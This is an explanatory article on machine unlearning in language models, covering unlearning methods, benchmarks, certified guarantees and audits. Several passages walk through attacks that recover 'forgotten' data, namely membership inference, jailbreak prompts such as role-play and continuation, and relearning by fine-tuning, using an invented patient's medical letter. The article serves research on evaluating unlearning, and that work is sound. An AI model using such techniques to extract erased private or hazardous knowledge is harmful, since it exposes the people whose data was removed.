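# How membership inference, jailbreaks and relearning attacks expose what machine unlearning leaves behind

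## What machine unlearning promises and how it is attacked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 for much simpler systems, but a large part of the current work concerns large language models. Removing data from a neural network is harder than deleting a file from a database, because the data isn't stored in one place. During training, each example slightly shifts a huge number of numerical weights, and later examples shift the same weights again, so nobody can identify the part of the model that a given document produced.

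Successful unlearning is hard to verify, and researchers often check for it by attacking the model. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give content that its developer trained it to withhold or forget. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model (trains it a little further) on a small amount of data to recover forgotten content that the data doesn't contain. All three are ways of finding a residual trace, meaning any property of the unlearned model that depends on the removed data and would be absent from a model trained without it.

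### Why developers want data out of a model

Suppose a liver clinic writes to the doctor of Hanne Vogt, an invented patient. The letter opens with her name, date of birth and address, then says that she began treatment for hepatitis C in March 2019. A company later trains a language model on several thousand of the clinic's letters, including this one. Vogt asks the company to erase her data under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds. The company can delete its copy of the letter in a minute, but that doesn't change the model weights the letter helped to set.

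Courts and regulators have only begun to deal with language models. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They also identify copyright as a source of pressure, since several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles.

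Dangerous knowledge is a different case because no one in particular owns it or asks for its deletion. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove from models any knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but attackers can get round a refusal. Developers can also filter dangerous text out before training, but users may put it back by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge keeps a model safe even after a jailbreak, because the jailbreak can't draw out what the model no longer knows.

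The clean remedy in all these cases is to delete the data and train again. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls this impractical for large models, because training is long and expensive and the developer needs the whole training set to repeat it. Requests also keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart. A developer with 30 days to act on each request cannot retrain once for both. A developer can split the training data so that a deletion means retraining only one part, but must do this before training starts.

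### Three purposes, three targets

Hanne Vogt, a newspaper and a biosecurity expert want different things from unlearning. Vogt wants it to be impossible to tell that the company ever used her letter. The model should predict it no better and no worse than letters from outside its training data, since an unusually high error would itself reveal the deletion. The newspaper's most direct complaint is that the model reproduces its articles word for word, and the model may well have learned about the events from other sources. The biosecurity expert needs the model to fail on a whole subject, whichever papers the company used, including on questions it could answer from documents nobody thought to list.

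Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) made an early argument in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the application. Their evidence comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They want the highest possible error on the deleted examples when removing a bias, but when protecting a user they want the error that a model would have had without the data. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing the influence of data and removing a capability in language models. For example, retraining a model without a listed set of virology papers would fully satisfy a deletion request, but the model might still answer virology questions using what it learned from textbooks.

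### The models and the data sets

The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the training data whose influence should stay. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to it. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the reference for perfect unlearning because it was never trained on the forget set. Utility is how well a model still performs on everything that unlearning was not meant to remove.

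Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining twice gives two different models. A definition of exact unlearning therefore has to cover the range of models that retraining could produce. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, unlearning is exact if the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as the weights retraining produces. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not establish this. Approximate unlearning updates the weights with less computation than retraining and aims for the retrained model without a guarantee of reaching it. Some approximate methods have formal guarantees on how far the result can be from retraining, but these rely on assumptions that large networks rarely meet.

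Experimenters usually also loosen the definition of the retrained model. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on the forget and retain data to get the original model, and a second copy on the retain data alone to get the retrained model. This takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but the second copy works as a reference only if the forget set was absent from pretraining. They therefore choose invented texts or texts they have reason to believe were not in the pretraining data.

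### How the methods change the weights

Liu and colleagues write the common form of the problem as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\ell$ for the prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the response a high probability. $y_f$ is the response the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know" to the prompt "What was Hanne Vogt treated for?" The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Methods differ mostly in the forget term, and several don't use a replacement answer.

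Gradient ascent is the simplest of these. Ordinary training moves the weights so that the loss on the data falls, and gradient ascent moves them so that the loss on the forget set rises. Writing $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, it minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the logarithm it pushes down has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that with this method utility quickly dropped to zero, forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, and the model ended up producing gibberish. They attribute this to the size of the steps, showing in a simple classifier that each step keeps moving the weights by about the same amount even after the model has forgotten an example.

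Gradient difference adds the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{diff}(\theta)=-L(D_f,\theta)+L(D_r,\theta)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, draw one retain example for each forget example, which keeps the cost proportional to the size of the deletion.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues started from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected ones:

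$$L_{NPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model, so $r$ starts at 1 and falls as forgetting proceeds. The gradient of the loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, so the two methods take the same first step. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the factor, and the updates shrink, though slowly if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the factor is still 0.18 when a passage has become ten billion times less likely than at the start. In the limit $\beta\to 0$, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

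Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, it minimises

$$L_{RMU}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{ref}(x)\rVert^2$$

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines $u$ as a random vector of length 1 and $c$ as a scale, so all text about the forbidden subject ends up as the same meaningless vector. The retain term keeps the activations for all other text close to those of the original model. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier form, called CUT, in which the direction of the push has a meaning. They take the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" some topic, subtract those for "You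 are an expert at" it, and move the model in the resulting direction. They update only three layers, so the method takes little compute, but this raises the question of what happens to the knowledge stored in the others.

SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, treats the original model as a teacher and the unlearned model as a student that should imitate it selectively. Let $d(x;\theta)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions on $x$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The student minimises

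$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r} d(x;\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(y\mid x;\theta)-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f} d(x;\theta)$$

with $N_r$ and $N_f$ the sizes of the two sets. The terms pull against each other and the loss oscillates, so in practice SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set, to move away from the teacher, and a pass over the retain set, to come back, with some extra retain passes at the end.

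On its own, SCRUB drives the error on the forget set very high. This is over-unlearning, in which the loss on forgotten data rises above its value in the retrained model and so reveals the deletion. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a rewinding step. They save the model after every pass, measure the final model's error on fresh examples of the same kind as the forget set, and return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. They use the fresh examples in place of a retrained model, which would take too much computation to train.

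### What the benchmarks count as forgotten

TOFU, the benchmark by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, in imitation of a private person whom only one web page mentions. Shared wording alone earns some credit on measures of text overlap (Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had trained on any of the authors, and 0.98 after), so the main score compares likelihoods instead. For each question the truth ratio is

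$$R=\frac{\text{average over wrong answers of } P(\text{wrong}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased right answer}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

If the model has retained the fact that an author writes historical fiction, it gives "romance" a much lower probability and $R$ is small. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap $D$ between the cumulative distributions of $R$ in the unlearned and the retrained model. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between the two distributions. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low score reduces it sharply.

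A method can get a better forget quality score simply because the forget set is small and the test has fewer questions to work with. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the p-value as $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $D$ is the measured gap. With two authors to forget, and hence 40 questions, a gap of about 0.30 is enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With twenty authors and 400 questions, a gap just under 0.10 is enough. The baselines in the original paper failed even on the small 1% task, where no method got a Llama model above 0.01. On larger forget sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. Researchers still use the benchmark and both its scores, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

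MUSE uses real text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter books and then tried to remove them. VerbMem measures how closely the model continues a passage in the original words, and KnowMem how well it answers questions about the content. Their third score, PrivLeak, covers Hanne Vogt's concern. It rests on Min-K% Prob, a membership test that looks at the words in a text which the model found least likely. Pick one text from the forget set and one that was never in training. The AUC is the probability that the model finds the forget-set text the more surprising of the two, and 0.5 means that the test has learned nothing. Then

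$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{AUC_{unlearned}-AUC_{retrained}}{AUC_{retrained}}\times 100$$

On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. The original model's AUC was close to 0 because practically every article in the forget set was familiar to it, which gives it a PrivLeak of −99.8. Negative values mean that the forget set still looks familiar, and positive values mean that it looks stranger than unseen text. Either exposes the forget set. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set scored 108.1, near the ceiling of about 113. NPO, also combined with retain-set training, scored 105.8, even though it had reduced verbatim recall to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. The only news result close to zero, 5.2, came from plain gradient ascent, but that model had stopped answering anything and scored 0 on the retain set.

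Papers on newer methods report better results. *GROM* (2026), for example, reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 on the news articles. A single figure like this deserves some caution because, as *EvoMU* (2026) points out, the test's results can vary a good deal with the random choice of texts. A PrivLeak near zero also rules out only the leakage that Min-K% Prob can detect.

Finally, WMDP tests for a capability. Li and colleagues had experts write roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that come close to dangerous knowledge without giving it away. The target score is 25%, the result of guessing among four options, and there is no comparison with a retrained model. The unlearning method is given related material, such as biology papers, but not the questions themselves. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on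 computer security, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell sharply, however. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such spillover to the method pushing on every feature of the activations alike. A model that still held the knowledge but could not express it in this format would also score near 25%.

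### What the attackers want and what they need

Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, in which the model no longer gives an answer but the influence of the data may still be recoverable. Ordinary benchmark questions cannot reveal which has occurred, though the attacks at least sometimes can. The attacks vary widely in what the attacker needs to carry them out.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access needed | What counts as success |
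|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | To know whether a record was in the training data | Queries that return probabilities; for the stronger versions also shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data with and without the record | Telling members from non-members better than is possible with the retrained model |
| Jailbreak | The forgotten content | Queries; the weights as well, if the attacker computes the prompt from the model's gradients | Content that the retrained model does not give to the same prompt |
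| Relearning attack | The forgotten content or capability | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Content beyond the fine-tuning data returns, and does not return in a retrained model after the same fine-tuning |

Training shadow models takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues left membership inference out of TOFU because one established protocol calls for more than 500 copies of the model. Researchers also disagree about how to summarise an attack's success. An average such as the AUC can suggest little risk even when the attack identifies a few people with near certainty. Many researchers therefore prefer the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly labels only 1% of non-members as members.

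Suppose an insurer wants to find out about Hanne Vogt after the company has unlearned her letter. The insurer already has her name, date of birth and address, so it can write the opening lines of a typical clinic letter about her. For membership inference, it compares the probability the model gives those lines with the probability it gives the same lines about invented people. If the lines about her are unusually likely, the letter was probably in the training data and the unlearning was incomplete. If they are unusually unlikely, someone probably tried to erase them. Either way, the insurer can infer that she was a patient at a liver clinic, even if it sees nothing about her treatment.

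The insurer can use a jailbreak to try to find out what she was treated for. When asked directly, the model outputs "I don't know." The insurer then prompts it to continue the letter from the opening lines, asks the question in another language, or tells it to answer as the clinic's secretary. The answer "hepatitis C" would be weak evidence that the model retains the letter, because it is a fair guess about any patient of a liver clinic and the retrained model might produce it too. The date "March 2019" would be much stronger evidence because it is hard to guess.

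If prompts fail and the insurer can obtain the weights or pay for fine-tuning, it can try relearning by briefly training the model on a few dozen letters about other patients of the clinic and then repeating the direct question. None of these letters mentions Hanne Vogt or her treatment, so this is benign relearning, a relearning attack whose fine-tuning data does not contain the content that returns. The date could still come back by luck, or because other letters in the retain set hint at it. The company can check this by fine-tuning a retrained model on the same letters. If that model cannot produce the date and the unlearned one can, the date was still in the weights.

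## What theory guarantees against the three attacks

An attack on an unlearned model may fail only because it is weak. A proof would also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Such proofs exist, and a single inequality covers membership inference, jailbreaks and relearning together. But obtaining this guarantee lowers the model's accuracy, and the experiments behind it use models much smaller than today's language models.

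### The definition

Suppose the company with the clinic's letters either trains on all of them and then unlearns Hanne Vogt's, or trains without her letter from the start. Both procedures involve randomness, so each can produce many different sets of weights. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) calls a removal certified if the two procedures are almost equally likely to produce any given set of weights.

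Write $U$ for the weights after unlearning and $R$ for the weights from the reference procedure, which never uses the forget set. A method provides (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every training set, every forget set and every collection $S$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta$$

If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Guo and colleagues describe δ as roughly the chance that the bound with ε alone fails. Experimenters often set δ to 0.00001.

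Guo and colleagues use a plainly retrained model as the reference. Sekhari and colleagues (2021) instead run the unlearning method on a retrained model with nothing to forget, so that any noise the method adds appears on both sides of the comparison. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) restates this second version. Neither reference model is trained on Vogt's letter, so both versions protect her. Neither version guarantees a useful model, however. A company could satisfy the second perfectly by replacing all its model's weights with random numbers, so an ε means little without the model's accuracy.

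### One inequality for every attack

An attacker who has the weights does something with them and either succeeds or fails. For an attack that involves no chance, let $S$ be the collection of all weights on which it succeeds. The definition then gives

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds on } U]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{attack succeeds on } R]+\delta$$

If the attack involves random choices, for example because the model samples its words, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore also on average. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property.

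All three attacks fit this description because each computes its result from the weights. The result is a text for a jailbreak, a fine-tuned model's answer for a relearning attack, and a yes or no for membership inference. Even ten thousand prompts followed by a week of fine-tuning are together one function of the weights, so the factor remains $e^\varepsilon$ no matter how long the attack runs. The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows the whole forget set, because the inequality holds for every fixed choice of data.

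For membership inference there is also a limit on accuracy. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe the attack as a game in which the attacker must tell a model that has unlearned a record from a model retrained without it. Suppose each case is equally likely. Let $t$ be the share of unlearned models that the attacker identifies and $f$ the share of reference models that the attacker mistakes for unlearned ones. With δ = 0, the definition gives $t\le e^\varepsilon f$ and $1-f\le e^\varepsilon(1-t)$. The balanced accuracy is $a=(t+1-f)/2$, and adding the two inequalities gives $2a\le e^\varepsilon(2-2a)$, so

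$$a\le\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.1, the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A relearning attack that succeeds on 5% of retrained models succeeds on at most 5.5% of unlearned ones. At ε = 1, these limits rise to 73.1% and 13.6%.

| ε | Balanced membership accuracy, at most | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, at most | Success of an attack that works on 5% of reference models, at most |
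|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

The guarantee is quite informative at small values of ε, but by ε = 5 it rules out almost nothing. If a model trained without Vogt's letter would name the right month by luck once in 120 attempts, then at ε = 1 an unlearned model names it at most about once in 44. The guarantee sets only an upper limit, and a particular attack may succeed much less often.

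### Why matching outputs is not enough

The definition compares weights, although most users see only outputs. A model with three weights shows why this stricter test matters. The model stores the month in which two patients began treatment. Its output is $a\cdot w_1$ for the first patient and $a\cdot w_2$ for the second. After training, $a=1$, $w_1=7$ and $w_2=3$, so the outputs stand for July and March. Both patients ask for erasure, and the company sets $a$ to zero. Both outputs are then zero, but $w_1$ and $w_2$ still hold the months.

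The unlearned model now outputs 0 for both patients, as does a retrained model with $a=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$. Both models answer every query identically, so membership inference is right only 50% of the time and a jailbreak can't recover anything. Suppose an attacker then obtains the weights and fine-tunes each model on the first patient's month alone. In the retrained model, $w_2$ and the output for Vogt stay at zero. In the unlearned model, gradient descent raises $a$ again because $w_1$ is still 7. With small steps and a squared-error loss, $a$ ends at 0.99 and the output for Vogt is 2.97, which rounds to 3, or March. An attacker could simply read $w_2$ in this model, but in a network with billions of weights nobody knows which ones to read.

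Weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal a deleted record. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each record affects exactly one weight, which is zero if the record is absent. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.0001 comes very close to retraining, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the record was in the training data. Certified methods therefore add noise, so that a small remaining difference no longer reveals whether the weights came from unlearning or retraining. Distance can also mislead in the other direction. Hayes and colleagues point out that two networks with the same units in a different order have very different weights but identical outputs.

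### Certificates for simple models

The first certificates were for models with a convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. With the usual penalty on large weights, such a loss has a single lowest point, and this makes it possible to calculate where retraining would end. Guo and colleagues' method for linear classifiers begins before anyone asks for a deletion. The developer adds a random linear term to the training loss, which shifts the lowest point by a random amount. When a request arrives, the developer takes one Newton step,

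$$\theta^-=\theta^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

where $\theta^*$ are the trained weights, $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The step lands near the new lowest point but usually misses it slightly, and the direction of the miss could give the record away. The random term hides it. For least-squares regression the step lands exactly, so the method needs no noise and achieves ε = 0. For other losses the bound on the error grows with each further deletion. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of weights, which alone rules the method out for language models.

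Differential privacy gives the same protection in advance. It ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small δ. The company can leave the model as it is when a deletion request comes in. But ε grows in proportion to the number of deleted records, so a strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one record weakens to ε = 10 for a hundred.

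Unlearning can often use less noise than differential privacy, because it only has to hide the removed data and the retain set is the same in both cases being compared. Heinzler and colleagues illustrate this with the median. Suppose a clinic publishes the median age of its patients, on a scale from 0 to 120. In the worst case, with about half the patients aged 0 and the rest 120, one extra record can move the median by 60 years. If the ages of the retained patients lie a year apart around the median, one extra record can move it by only half a year. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 581 years in the first case and 4.8 in the second. They apply the same idea to two certified methods from 2021, Neel and colleagues' Descent-to-Delete and Sekhari and colleagues' Newton update. Heinzler and colleagues assume that the developer still has the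 whole retain set, and they leave open how to compute the smaller noise level efficiently.

These guarantees depend on the shape of the loss. *SoK* (2026) notes that the loss of a modern deep network isn't convex and that these methods scale poorly to such networks.

### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a way to do without any assumption about the loss. Their main method first scales the original weights down, if necessary, until their overall length is at most $C_0$. It then fine-tunes on the retain set with

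$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\big(\text{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\xi_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $\text{clip}_{C_1}$ limits its length to $C_1$, $\gamma$ is the step size, $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise. The proof compares these steps with the same steps started from a retrained model. The two limits control how far apart the models can start and how far each step can separate them, while the noise blurs the difference that remains. Afterwards the developer repairs the model with ordinary fine-tuning on retained data only, which is post-processing and leaves the certificate intact.

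They tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 by deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 20,000 weights reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. With a larger image network, they applied unlearning only to the three layers they had added on top, because the rest had been trained on public data. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, reaching 60% accuracy took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50.

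In one of the small-network runs, the 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one pass through the data. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survives the noise. That is a little puzzling, because with their published settings of $\gamma=0.01$ and $\lambda=50$, each step halves the weights, leaving less than a billionth of the original values after 30 steps. The noise added at each step has a length of about 35, while the original weights, after scaling, had a length of at most 20.

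*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that such a certificate can save much computation. The proof holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If a fixed number of steps turned the original model into a good unlearned model, the same number of steps would turn random weights into a model that is almost as good. Unlearning in far fewer steps than retraining would therefore also provide a faster way to train from scratch. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning didn't restore it.

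Their alternative adds noise to one block of the weights at a time and replaces the worst-case starting distance with a measured one. When they deleted one class from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining. However, the certificate now depends on how accurate the measurement is. They estimate the distance from ten pairs of training runs, one with the full data and one with the deleted examples replaced. That takes far more computation than retraining once, so it makes sense only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar requests. If the estimate is too low, the developer can recalculate ε for the same model, but the new value will be higher.

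A certificate can also fail because someone uses the method where its assumptions don't hold. An audit can detect this by using the accuracy bound in reverse, since an attacker who is right 90% of the time shows that ε is at least 2.2. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, extend this by guessing the membership of many examples at once, which lets them prove much larger values. They audited a method related to the Newton step, whose proof requires a convex loss. On a neural network trained on CIFAR-100, its ε was at least 142.5. Two methods with no certificate, gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on retained data, had lower bounds of around 80.

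The audit is weaker evidence when it finds nothing. For one of Koloskova and colleagues' methods, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the noise was so slight that the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. The method may protect data far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit may be too weak to find the leak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the lower bound and the certified ε on convex problems, where the analysis is easier, but their result doesn't establish which explanation is right for neural networks.

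### What the guarantee leaves out

The inequality limits an attacker's success only relative to the reference model, which may already reveal too much. Suppose another patient's letter, which the company keeps, mentions that Vogt started treatment in the same week of March 2019. A retrained model might then often give the date, and perfect unlearning would allow the unlearned model to do the same. The same problem arises with dangerous knowledge, for which a complete forget set often doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues point out that unlearning requests for language models may concern facts or abilities learned from unknown training records.

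The inequality also assumes that the attacker's other knowledge would be the same whichever procedure the company followed. This assumption fails if the attacker kept a copy of the original model, because Vogt's letter helped set its weights. Noise in the unlearned model cannot protect Vogt from that attacker. Koloskova and colleagues' definition extends to a series of deletions, but only if people don't choose their requests in response to the models already released.

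### Methods that use only the forget set

Gradient ascent and NPO, in their basic forms, have no certificate and use no retained data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods cannot reliably reach the retrained model if the original model was trained in stages, as most language models are. Its target is weaker than (ε, δ)-unlearning, since it requires only that the outputs on test questions be close to those of the retrained model.

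Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than data. Train two models on the same data sets in opposite orders, and they end with slightly different weights. Then apply the same gradient ascent to both. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the weights at the start, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

where $M$ depends only on the forget set and the step size. In a direction where $M$ equals 0.1, the gap is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Eventually the two models are so far apart that at most one of them can be close to the retrained model, and the method has no way of knowing which order it is dealing with.

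The theorem does not cover the first few unlearning steps in a deep network, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four data sets in four different orders, then unlearned the data set of refusals to unsafe requests. After one pass of unlearning, the effect on school mathematics accuracy differed by over 20% between orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals had come last in training. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last.

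This is good evidence that the order of training matters, but "impossibility" overstates the result. The theorem assumes a single retrained model as the target for both orders. A developer who knows the order could retrain in the same order, giving each model its own target, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues' version of the definition explicitly allows the target to depend on data order. The theorem also doesn't cover certified methods or methods that use retained data, such as gradient difference. The experiments compare unlearned models with each other, so they don't measure how far any of them is from a retrained model.

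For large language models, developers mostly rely on methods without a proven ε. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", accepts that developers often cannot retrain a model for comparison but argues that their wording should match what they can guarantee. If they have shown only that a model no longer reveals some content under a particular test, they should call the result something like non-disclosure.

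### Checking that unlearning took place

Even a sound certificate describes a procedure, and Vogt has only the company's word that it followed that procedure. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that neither the weights nor a training log can prove it. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest company can therefore replace the batches in its log that contain Vogt's letter with batches that don't but that produce nearly the same step. After this replacement, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, the log still leads to the model the company already had, within the tolerance that an inspector must allow for rounding errors.

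Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to define unlearning by a model's final weights, since the same weights can come from training with or without a record. This objection is strong against methods that only aim for weights close to those of a retrained model. It is weaker against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which depends on how likely each procedure is to produce the weights, not just whether it could. They accept that certified methods provide rigorous guarantees, but only if someone verifies that the company ran the certified algorithm.

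*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under an assumption about how the data are distributed, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of reproducing the step that another example caused. Forging therefore hardly ever happens by accident, which weakens the excuse that a model would have turned out the same anyway. But a company that sets out to deceive can search for suitable batches or construct them. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would require the company to prove to an outside auditor that it carried out the unlearning algorithm correctly.

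## Membership inference against the unlearned model

Without a certificate, a developer has to attack an unlearned model to find out what information it still leaks. In the usual membership test, the attacker sees only the final model and must decide whether a particular record was unlearned or was never in the training data. The task is easier for an attacker who can also compare the final model with the original. The result depends heavily on the attack. Some unlearning methods that look nearly perfect under a simple attack leak substantial information under one that treats each record separately.

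### Forgotten or never seen?

In Hayes and colleagues' game, a challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a record from the forget set; if tails, the challenger picks one from the same population that was never in training. The attacker receives the record and the unlearned model and has to say how the coin landed, which random guessing gets right half the time.

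The attacker in this game has the whole record, knows the training and unlearning algorithms, and can draw more data from the same population. An insurer investigating Hanne Vogt might have only the opening lines of her letter and a rough idea of how the company trained its model. Hayes and colleagues accept that their assumptions may be unrealistic, but they want an attack as close to optimal as possible. The company has all this information, so it can run the attack as an audit.

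Ordinary membership inference can assume that a model predicts its training data unusually well. Over-unlearning breaks this assumption by making the model predict the removed records unusually badly. An attacker who practises on models that learned a record but never unlearned it may therefore look for unusually good predictions and miss the evidence.

### One rule for all records, or one for each

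Many evaluations of unlearning have used what Hayes and colleagues call population attacks. The attacker collects the model's outputs on many forgotten and unseen records, fits one rule to separate the two groups, and applies it to every record. In the version by Kurmanji and colleagues, the attacker fits the rule on half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen records, then tests it on the remaining records from both groups. This attacker has labelled examples from the model under attack, which a real attacker would rarely have.

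A single loss cutoff works poorly because some records are much harder to predict than others. Suppose the attacker measures a model's average loss per word. A routine appointment letter has a loss of 2.4 even if the model never saw it. Vogt's letter contains unusual details, so its loss would be about 3.2 if the model had never seen it and is about 3.0 after imperfect unlearning. If the attacker treats every letter below some cutoff as seen in training, no cutoff classifies both letters correctly, because the unseen letter has the lower loss. The evidence that the model retains something of Vogt's letter is that its loss is about 0.2 lower than it would be if the model had never seen it.

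### How U-LiRA works

U-LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues built for this purpose, fits a separate rule for each record. It adapts an earlier membership attack called LiRA by adding the unlearning step to the attacker's rehearsals. To test Vogt's letter, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. Collect similar letters, add Vogt's, and train a shadow model on them.
2. Apply the company's unlearning method to her letter and note the loss that the resulting model gives it.
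3. Train another shadow model on the same letters without hers and note its loss on her letter.
4. Repeat this with fresh sets of letters, then fit one Gaussian curve to the losses from models that forgot her letter and another to the losses from models that never saw it.
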